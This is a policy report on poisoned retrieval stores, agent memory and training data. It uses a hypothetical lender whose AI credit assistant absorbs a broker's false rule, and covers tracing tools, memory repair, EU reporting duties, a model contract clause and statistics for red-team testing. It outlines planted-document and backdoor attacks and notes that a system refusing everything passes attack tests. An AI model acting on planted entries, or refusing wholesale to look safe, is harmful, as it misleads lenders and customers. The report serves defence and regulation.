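In tests against nine attacks on five datasets, the tracing method RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. On two of the datasets, another tracing method, RAGForensics, missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned passages from the four attacks that make a system refuse to answer.

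RAGOrigin needs the same question and answer, plus a model that outputs its word probabilities, such as a small open model. It still worked when researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the error and before the trace. But it handles only single questions, so it ignores anything the officer and the assistant said earlier.

The clustering step always produces two groups, so the program will flag some passages even if all of them are sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check recognised 97% of such errors.

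The main tests of both tools used five poisoned texts per question, while the lender has one poisoned text. Both tools also treat every reported error as real. A dishonest broker could report a correct answer as wrong to get the genuine policy removed, so a person should confirm each finding.

Methods that flag whole passages can flag too much. In Cui and Liu's tests on Natural Questions, 92% to 98% of the text these methods flagged was harmless. Cui and Liu's own tool hides one passage at a time and reruns the prompt, then does the same with sentences and phrases until it finds the shortest text that causes the error. On average, between 0.3% and 13% of the text it flagged was harmless, depending on the attack. With such a tool, the lender might be able to remove one sentence and keep the product terms around it.

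### Following the fault into memory

Suppose the log shows that the paragraph was in the prompt in 40 loan cases. The assistant saved notes on 11 of them and drew a general lesson from those notes, leaving it with 12 false memories. The lesson then shaped the answers in 15 more cases, where the search never selected the paragraph because officers worded their questions differently.

If each record lists its parents, as in a good provenance record, a program can find all of these. Let $p$ be the false passage and $D_n$ the list of suspect items after $n$ rounds:

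$$D_0 = \{p\}, \qquad D_{n+1} = D_n \cup \{x : \text{parents}(x) \cap D_n \neq \varnothing\}$$

Each round adds every answer, note or lesson that drew on something already on the list. The first round adds the 40 answers, the second the 11 notes, the third the lesson and the fourth the 15 later answers. The fifth adds nothing, so the search ends with 55 answers to review. Some of these are probably sound, because the assistant may have sometimes ignored the paragraph. Rerunning each case without the suspect entries would show which answers change.

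An ordinary log of tool calls can't replace these parent records because, as Leong points out, it shows events and their times but not which data went into which action. Research offers little help with the remaining steps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found none with a formal method that both carries a deletion through to dependent entries, summaries and later actions and proves that nothing remains.

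Deleting only the paragraph doesn't stop the wrong answers, because the lesson stays in memory. To check whether poisoning caused an error, RAGForensics removes the blamed passages, asks the question again, and rules out poisoning if the answer stays the same. Here the lesson would keep the answer the same, and the lender would wrongly clear the broker. The investigator should repeat the test with memory switched off.

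### Removing entries or restoring a snapshot

The easiest repair is to ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The request was the same in every case and did not identify the false memory. Where poisoning had succeeded, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases on average, but they did this while keeping all the sound memories the test required in only 56.1%. The results depended heavily on the agent software. With the same model and memory system, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 93% of cases and HERMES in 24%.

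Removal by source works better than removal by content, according to *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for memory operations. Its developers planted 30 false entries in a memory store and scored seven recovery procedures with

$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

where $ER$ is the share of false entries removed, $UR$ the share of useful memory kept, and $RR$ the resistance to the false entries coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. But no automatic procedure could remove a false instruction embedded in an otherwise sound memory from a trusted source without destroying the sound part. The developers' tool sends such entries to a person, and by default its deletions are reversible.

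The alternative is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the store from before the attack. Suppose the assistant has written 900 notes since the broker uploaded the sheet. Restoring the snapshot from the night before the upload removes the 12 false notes along with 888 sound ones.

| Repair | False notes removed | Sound notes lost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage only | 0 of 12 | None | Nothing more |
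| Remove everything derived from it | All 12, if the parent records are complete | Few | Reliable parent records |
| Restore a snapshot | All 12 | 888 | A snapshot older than the false passage |
| Restore, then readmit notes with sound parents | All 12, if the parent records are complete | Those with missing records | A snapshot and parent records |

The last option suits the lender best, because a note with no parent record stays out until someone has checked it. However, only 27 of the works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offer any way to roll back. The survey also warns that a rollback must not restore permissions that have since lapsed. For example, restoring last month's snapshot might give the broker an upload right that the lender has since withdrawn, or bring back a customer's data that the lender has erased. The lender should reapply all such changes before putting the restored store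 into service.

Afterwards, the lender should ask the original questions again in several wordings, with memory switched on. This check can still miss traces of the poisoned entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that separates what an ordinary search can still find from what someone could recover by reading the surviving records directly. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) notes that verified forgetting remains an open problem. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed content from a confidential document that the company had supposedly deleted.

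The lender must then review all 55 cases, starting with loans it hasn't paid out yet. Some customers will be able to repay, so the lender should redo the income checks before changing any decision. It should also mark the cases so the supplier leaves them out of the next training set until the review is finished.

### Repairing a trained model

If the supplier has already fine-tuned a version on the bad approvals, it can return to the previous version while it fine-tunes the general-purpose model again without the bad files. Fine-tuning again should be affordable with 50,000 files, but retraining the general-purpose model itself would cost far more. A supplier that trains separate models on separate groups of files needs to retrain only the models whose groups contain bad files.

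Retraining works only if the supplier has found most of the bad files. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that removing a known part of the manipulated data and retraining on the remaining training data often left the harmful effect in place. If a contractor planted 1,000 files to create a backdoor and the supplier found 200, the other 800 would still exceed the 750 that the *SilentCall* attack needed.

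Further fine-tuning on correct examples takes less computation but, as with the file-path backdoor, it can leave the planted behaviour in place. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining. One common method adjusts the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted examples while continuing to train it on the rest. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several methods on image classifiers and language models. Even when the researchers identified the poisoned examples and allowed a generous amount of computation, no method reliably removed the effects. The language models were small and old, and newer methods may do better. Still, a supplier who relies on unlearning should have to show that the resulting model behaves like one retrained without the poisoned files, including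 on inputs that contain the trigger, if it is known.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Investigators need logs that nobody can change, but the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in many cases, have their data erased. Correction is easier to reconcile with a permanent log, because the lender can correct the active note and add a log entry explaining that the earlier one was wrong. The old entry remains an accurate record of what the assistant wrote that day.

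Erasure is harder. The GDPR exempts data from erasure if the lender needs it to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims, which should cover logs for as long as the law requires them. These exemptions don't justify keeping every customer's details forever in case someone wants to investigate.

Three techniques reduce the conflict:

- The log can hold a hash of each note, while the text stays in an ordinary database where the lender can delete it. A plain hash isn't enough, because someone could hash "Customer 48213 needs no income check" with every possible customer number and look for a match. The software should add a long random value before hashing, store it with the text and delete both together.
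- The log can refer to customers by random identifiers, with names and details in a separate table. Deleting a customer's row breaks the connection, unless the remaining details are enough to identify the person.
- The software can encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This also covers old backups, provided no copy of the key survives.

After the lender erases an entry, an investigator can still see that it existed, when the assistant wrote it and what it was derived from, but can't read its contents. The lender should therefore trace an incident before erasing the records involved, if the law allows enough time.

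Data-protection authorities haven't fully settled whether these techniques count as erasure. In 2018, the French authority, CNIL, accepted in guidance on blockchains that destroying keys comes close to the effect of erasure, but left open whether the two are equivalent. The April 2025 draft blockchain guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treat hashed and encrypted personal data as generally still personal, and state that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to comply. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for every holder, since it matters whether that holder can identify the person. By that reasoning, a hash whose random value no longer exists is probably not personal data, but none of these texts covers AI agent logs.

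Trained models raise the same question. In December 2024, the Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that they may order a developer to delete a model. It did not say when one person's request requires a developer to retrain the model.

### When the lender and supplier must report

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

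- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority. For the credit assistant, these duties matter in practice from 2 December 2027.

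Loss of integrity alone therefore isn't a serious incident. A false passage that nobody has retrieved doesn't have to be reported under Article 73. The 55 loans made without income checks are a borderline case, since a customer's debt may not count as harm to property. Any GDPR breach could arguably qualify because data protection is a fundamental right, but then almost every data error in a high-risk system would be a serious incident. The case for reporting would be much clearer if the false rule had excluded applicants of one ethnic origin.

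If the lender, as deployer, has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authority and suspend use, even if nobody has been harmed yet. After a serious incident, the supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This is another reason to hide the paragraph and keep a copy before deleting anything.

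The GDPR, by contrast, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Alteration is enough, even if nobody outside the organisation has seen the data. The controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach internally, including those it doesn't report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notification only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The lender should follow the existing rule unless that proposal has become law.

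If a contractor changes the decisions in a hundred customers' files, that is a breach. The broker's paragraph isn't one by itself, because it contains no personal data. It is less clear whether the 11 case notes are a breach. They contain false statements about customers, but a narrow reading would exclude them because the assistant created new records rather than altering old ones, and the broker had permission to upload the sheet. Still, the notes helped put people into debt they may not be able to repay, so the lender would be wise to record a breach and assess whether it must notify anyone.

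A lender covered by DORA has a third duty, to report incidents, which DORA defines to include harm to the integrity of data. The lender has to report only major incidents. It must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

| Rule | Is loss of integrity enough? | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, one of the four outcomes must follow | Supplier; the lender informs the supplier and the authority | Usually 15 days |
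| GDPR, Article 33 | Yes, if a security breach alters personal data and a risk to people is likely | Lender, for its own customers' data | 72 hours |
| DORA | Yes, if the incident is major | Lender, if within scope | First notice within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness |

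## Writing a requirement that can be checked

The reporting rules apply only after something has gone wrong. A rule meant to keep out false entries, or to limit their effects, must tell someone what to do beforehand, and an inspector must be able to check whether they did it. The most obvious wording does not meet that condition.

### Result, process or tested level

"The stores must be free of poisoning" is a duty of result, which means it sets an outcome and lets the supplier choose any method. There are serious arguments for this kind of requirement. A customer with a loan they can't repay doesn't care which controls the lender ran. The wording also stays current when methods change, and nobody can satisfy it with paperwork.

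Nobody can verify the supplier's promise either. Poisoning depends on intent, and the broker's paragraph reads exactly like an honest mistake. An inspector would have to know the truth about 200,000 passages. If one of them is false, a random sample of 4,000 has a 2% chance of including it, and the inspector might still not recognise it. Testing the model reveals a backdoor only if someone happens to try the trigger. Checking can prove that the supplier broke the promise, if it turns up a false entry, but it can't prove that the supplier kept it. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks.

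A supplier's promise of data integrity can still settle who pays after an incident. Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a law firm's advice to buyers, includes data-integrity warranties among its recommended contract terms. The warranty should define integrity, because the draft standard defines it as "accuracy and completeness", and a supplier who accepted that definition would be promising that every passage is true.

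A duty of process requires controls and records, such as an approval for each document and a log of every deletion. An inspector can check these without knowing anything about attacks, and a missing record is a clear breach. Investigators will also need the records later.

The danger is that a requirement is met only on paper. If one reviewer approved 400 product sheets in an hour, every sheet has an approval, but the approvals are worthless. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending every action an agent takes to a human reviewer, which satisfies the wording of the AI Act's rule on human oversight but defeats its purpose.

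A control can also be in place and still not work. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions and planted 150 false items per model in the documents the assistant read. An item counted as successful if it later caused a wrong payment or sent data to the wrong place. In one condition, the software labelled memories from outside documents as untrusted and showed the model the labels. In another, it also enforced the labels, so that an untrusted memory could not lead to a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it.

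| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

A rule that required only trust labels would have passed all six systems in the middle column, including the one that failed two-thirds of the time. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%.

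A requirement to reach a tested level would have revealed the difference. It would also let suppliers choose their own methods and buyers compare suppliers. The AI Act already provides some basis for this, since Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, as Nolte and colleagues note. However, a test result covers only the attacks tried and the version tested. Motwani points out that an update can make a model stop following labels.

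The most workable rule probably combines the last two. It would set process duties for admitting data, keeping records and making repairs, and require tests of whether the controls have any effect. A promise of a particular result belongs in the warranty, where it determines who bears the loss.

### A model clause

The following clause could go into a contract, a standard or, with some changes, a law. Its annex lists the kinds of attack to test and the "protected steps", which are the actions and decisions that a false entry must not cause.

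1. Scope. This clause covers the system's training data, retrieval stores and agent memory, including indexes, summaries, backups and copies, and any outside content the system reads in use.
2. Integrity claim. For each store, the provider must state which property it guarantees, against whom, up to how many false entries and on what evidence. If it guarantees nothing for a store, it must state that too.
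3. Write control. Whoever operates a store must list every write path, who may use it and for which subjects. No person or agent may admit its own entry if the entry could affect a protected step.
4. Provenance. Each entry must carry its source, admission time, admitting person or process, parent entries, permitted uses and expiry. Software outside the model must write this record. A summary takes the lowest trust label among its parents.
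5. Use. The software must block a protected step that relies on an untrusted entry, or on an entry outside its permitted uses. The step may go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or an authorised person does so through a channel that the entry's source does not control.
6. Testing. An independent tester must attack the system before release, after every change of model or memory software, and at least once a year. The tester must make at least 300 independent attempts for each kind of attack in the annex, adapted to the defences. The system passes if none succeeds and if the defences reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed correctly without extra questions by no more than 15 percentage points.
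7. Logs. For every answer that bears on a protected step, the operator must record the identifiers and versions of all entries in the prompt, and keep them for as long as the decision can cause a loss. The text must stay in separate storage where the operator can delete personal data.
8. Repair. The operator must block a suspect entry within one working day of a credible report, without deleting it, and trace everything derived from it within ten. It must then correct the stores and review the affected decisions. The parties must rehearse this once a year with a harmless planted entry.
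9. Duties. The provider answers for the training data, the software controls and the tests. The deployer answers for the entries it admits, the confirmations and the logs. An outside data supplier must sign what it delivers, describe how it checked the data and report any fault it discovers within two working days. Whoever opens a write path that is missing from the list answers for it.

The clause must spell out points 3, 4 and 7 because a supplier can deliver a working product without them. *ContextNest* (2026) observes that the basic RAG design has no mechanism to track authorship, enforce versions, detect later tampering or record which document versions informed an answer. For agent memory, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends keeping much the same details as point 4. It adds that attaching a citation doesn't turn an agent's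 interpretation into primary evidence, which is why naming a trusted parent can't by itself raise a summary's label.

One objection to point 7 is that it adds surveillance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that a log "contains the data it aims to protect", and at the lender it would also show what every officer asked and when. Separate storage deals with part of this. The lender should also limit access to people investigating an incident and forbid managers from using the log to assess staff. Some intrusion remains, because identifiers alone can reveal which officer handled which customer, but restricting the log to protected steps keeps out most of the day's questions. The Commission and the EU's data-protection board plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI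 Act with clear guidelines*.

### The clause at the lender

The lender's annex would name three protected steps: waiving an income check, changing the account that receives a loan, and applying one officer's lesson to everyone's cases. The broker is an outside data supplier and may write only about product terms.

Under point 3, someone from credit policy reads the broker's sheet before the sync. If that person misses the paragraph about returning customers, the assistant may still repeat it to an officer. Point 5 then applies when the officer records the waiver in the lending system. Because the waiver is supported only by a product sheet and not by a lending rule, the software sends it to credit policy for confirmation. If someone confirms it carelessly, the log under point 7 at least identifies the other cases in which the paragraph was in the prompt.

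The clause would not catch everything. A credit manager and a colleague could approve a false rule together. A false statement about fees would not involve any protected step, so a customer might get a wrong quote.

The maker of the underlying general-purpose model is also an outside data supplier, and it is unlikely to sign a lender's clause. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the same weakness in the AI Act, under which the provider can warn the deployer about a model's risks only if the model's maker has disclosed them. Under point 2, the lender's supplier would have to state that it guarantees nothing about the data behind that model. The lender would then know that it depends on point 5 and the tests for protection against a backdoor in that model.

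An auditor could check much of this in a few days. The list of write paths should match the accounts the database accepts. An upload from a broker's account that contains a lending rule should stop in the holding area. The lender should produce the record, the approval and every earlier version for each of twenty passages picked at random. The time between approvals shows whether anyone read the sheets. The annual rehearsal tests the repair process, because the auditor knows which notes the planted entry produced and can see whether the lender finds them all.

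### The clause for an agent that searches the open web

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an agent that looks for spare parts on the web, orders them and pays the sellers. Nobody can control who writes web pages, and no seller has signed point 9. Point 3 therefore covers only what the agent saves. The provider can claim that no web page alone will cause a payment to a new account, but not that the pages are true.

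Upholding that claim requires extra exchanges with the user even when nobody is attacking. In Motwani's tests without planted items, every model got 86% of requests right without asking the user anything once the software enforced the labels, 3 to 14 points lower than with no defence. The workload contained 15 genuine facts that arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. Each required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, making 15 exchanges in 105 requests (14%). After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own.

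The burden therefore depends on how many new outside facts the agent needs. If 60 of the manufacturer's next 100 orders go to new sellers, the buyer will have to confirm 60 accounts, and the agent will exceed the 15-point limit in point 6. The parties could agree on a higher limit, or protect only first payments above €500 and accept the smaller losses. They should state that choice in the annex because it determines how much an attacker can steal without facing any control.

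The simulated user in these tests always knew the right answer, but a real buyer might copy the account number from the same false page. Point 5 therefore requires a separate channel, such as a phone number the company already had.

Rules of this kind can also shut out minority sources. A new workshop with one web page has no second trusted source to confirm its details, so a strict two-source rule would send its orders to large sellers. Motwani cites work by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%. The clause restricts only actions, so the agent may still find, quote and recommend the workshop, and a phone call can replace the second source. But a hurried buyer may prefer the seller that needs no call. An auditor can measure the effect on new sellers by comparing how many orders go to first-time sellers with the defence on and off.

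### How an auditor should judge the tests

If no attack succeeds, the defence may be good, but the attacks may also have been feeble or too few.

The auditor should first check how often the attacks succeed with the defences switched off. Only 2% of the planted items worked against Claude Haiku 5.5 without any defence, so a success rate of zero with the defence is almost no evidence that the defence works. One remedy is to run a more easily fooled model, such as Llama 4 Maverick, in the same software and see whether the software stops any attacks by itself.

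The tester must also design attacks for the specific defence. Motwani used fixed, simply worded templates and therefore treats the success rates without enforcement as lower bounds. The reranker described earlier lost nearly all its benefit once researchers wrote passages to get past it. The tester should see the full design and have several rounds to learn from failures. The auditor should ask for the best attack's success rate, because an average over many weak attacks hides it.

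Adaptation complicates the counting because attempts that build on one another aren't independent. To solve this, the tester can first search for the strongest attack, then stop changing the method and apply it to 300 new cases with different customers, questions and documents, counting only those cases.

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 attempts,

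$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A system that fails 1% of the time would therefore get a clean result in slightly under 5% of such tests, and a worse system even less often. This is what it means to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. In general the upper limit after a clean result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
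|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the tester had decided in advance to allow one success, the same 1% limit would take 473 attempts.

A repeated test case should count only once. Each of Motwani's models was tested on 150 planted items, but only 108 of the documents were distinct. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.0% for 150 independent attempts and 2.7% for 108. The real uncertainty is larger still, because all the documents came from templates for three kinds of attack.

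The limit also applies only to the kind of attack tried, so 300 failed attacks using product sheets set no limit for attacks that plant a false memory through an employer's website. If a tester divides 300 attempts equally among three kinds of attack, the limit for each kind is 3%, which is why the clause asks for 300 attempts of each.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The lender therefore needs to limit how often a broker can upload, and to notice when the same broker keeps submitting rejected sheets.

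A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% is within the limit but would fail the test 78% of the time, so even an honest supplier will be tempted to run it again. With repeated runs, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one clean result in 20 tries. The auditor should see the record of every run and insist on new test cases after each repair.

A system that refuses every request passes any attack test, so the auditor must also compare performance on ordinary tasks with the defences on and off. Some of these tasks must depend on genuine outside facts, or the comparison will miss the defences' main drawback. With 300 tasks and a result of 86%, the margin of error is about four points either way. The comparison can also reveal bad design. When Motwani's software showed labels without enforcing them, the share of tasks that Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed without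 involving the user fell to between 70% and 75%, compared with 86% with enforcement. The software had been merging the user's answers with untrusted notes, so the agents stopped trusting those answers and asked again.

Small firms will object to the cost. The basic test is affordable, since Motwani, an independent researcher, ran the six models in four days and others can now reuse the code. Adapted attacks need skilled people and cost more. A supplier can spread that cost by testing the common software once for all its customers, leaving each lender to check its own folders and permissions. A firm whose assistant only drafts letters may have no protected steps and so nothing to test under point 6. EU lawmakers have tended to respond to this objection by supporting small firms, and the European Parliament backed extending small-firm measures to somewhat larger companies, according to PubAffairs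 Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Exempting small lenders altogether would be hard to defend, because their customers can lose just as much.

### Five ways to make the rule

| Route | Speed | Reach | Enforceability | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the AI Act | Eight months for the Omnibus, over three years for the Act | All high-risk systems in the EU | Fines and removal from the market | Members of Parliament, but only for agents in general |
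| Commission guidelines | Months, with delays | The same systems, within the existing wording | Not binding | One member asked for clarification; an advisory body has discussed agents |
| Harmonised standards | Three years for the first one | Providers who choose to follow them | Auditors can check them; conformity gives a legal presumption | CEN-CENELEC, in a draft definition |
| Procurement conditions | The next contract | The parties to the contract | Audit, withheld payment, termination | Penningtons; in part, the 2025 joint guidance |
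| Liability | Years after the harm | Anyone with a loss the law covers | Depends on evidence of the cause | The Commission, which withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025 |

Only an amendment could apply Article 10's quality criteria to a live retrieval store. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act requires continuous risk management but not continuous data governance. They point to Article 17, which requires procedures for data operations performed "before and for the purpose of" the release. An amendment would have to extend Articles 10 and 17 to data that a system retrieves or stores in memory during use, and give deployers a matching duty. The European Commission (2025) says it can change some parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, but other changes must go through the full legislative procedure.

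That procedure can be quick. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the law took effect in July. But the Omnibus mostly postponed duties, and a deadline was approaching, so new duties would probably take longer.

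The two proposals made during those months would not have closed the gap, because neither would have made the lender's passages count as training data. A leading lawmaker wanted the revision to cover agents explicitly (Bertuzzi, *EU AI law changes should cover AI agents, ban sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee drafted an opinion that added "actions" to the outputs in the definition of an AI system (DDG, *AI Act*, 2026).

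Critics object that detailed rules quickly become outdated, and a list of attacks in the Act itself certainly would. Article 8, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, already ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The law could therefore name the stores and the duties, and leave the list of attacks to an annex or standard that experts revise each year.

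Guidelines could help with Article 15 sooner. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act already requires the Commission to write them. They could confirm that "system vulnerabilities" include the write paths into a retrieval store or memory. They could also address hidden instructions in content an agent reads, which *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press) finds missing from the Act's list of attacks. But the Commission tends to be late. Its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026 and appeared on 19 May, Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. According to the compliance firm Enzai, such guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word.

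There is some political interest in clarification. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how it will regulate agents, MLex reports. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*). In November, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for its advice, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

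Standards suit a clause like this one because auditors already work with them. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the quality-management standard as a set of controls that organisations can implement and audit. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and Lumenova AI gives 12 July 2026 as the approval date of the quality-management standard. The cybersecurity draft already defines poisoning to include retrieved data, so supporters of a wider rule should concentrate on getting the draft's scope clause to cover that data too. Nannini and colleagues say that OWASP's list of agent risks came too late for the working drafts. The dataset standard may also have room for a wider rule, since CEN-CENELEC describe its subject as "any data", with training data as one example.

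Committees can standardise only what they know how to test. Davenport explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the working group on data left out one paragraph of Article 10 because it lacked earlier work to build on and could not see how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". A requirement that data be "free of poisoning" would raise the same difficulty. A requirement to test with 300 poisoning attempts of a described kind would avoid it.

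A contract is the fastest route, and it can cover the folder permissions that the cybersecurity standard leaves out. Besides warranties, Penningtons recommends audit rights, notification deadlines, performance standards and an explicit allocation of liability. A ten-person lender can't impose these terms on a large supplier, but a trade association or a public buyer could publish a common clause. Suppliers who accept it for one large customer have less reason to refuse it to others.

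Liability works slowly, and only after someone has suffered a loss. The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates only injury, property damage and loss of private data. A borrower with an unaffordable loan probably has a purely financial loss and would have to rely on national or consumer-credit law. The borrower would also have to show that a false passage caused the approval, which is nearly impossible without the lender's logs. A court or a contract can ease this burden by presuming that whoever should have kept a missing log was at fault, which would give both the lender and its supplier a reason to keep one.

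It makes sense for the lender to start by putting the clause into its next contract and its agreements with brokers, and by pressing for the wider definition while the cybersecurity standard is still a draft. Closing the gap in Article 10 will have to wait until legislators reopen the Act.
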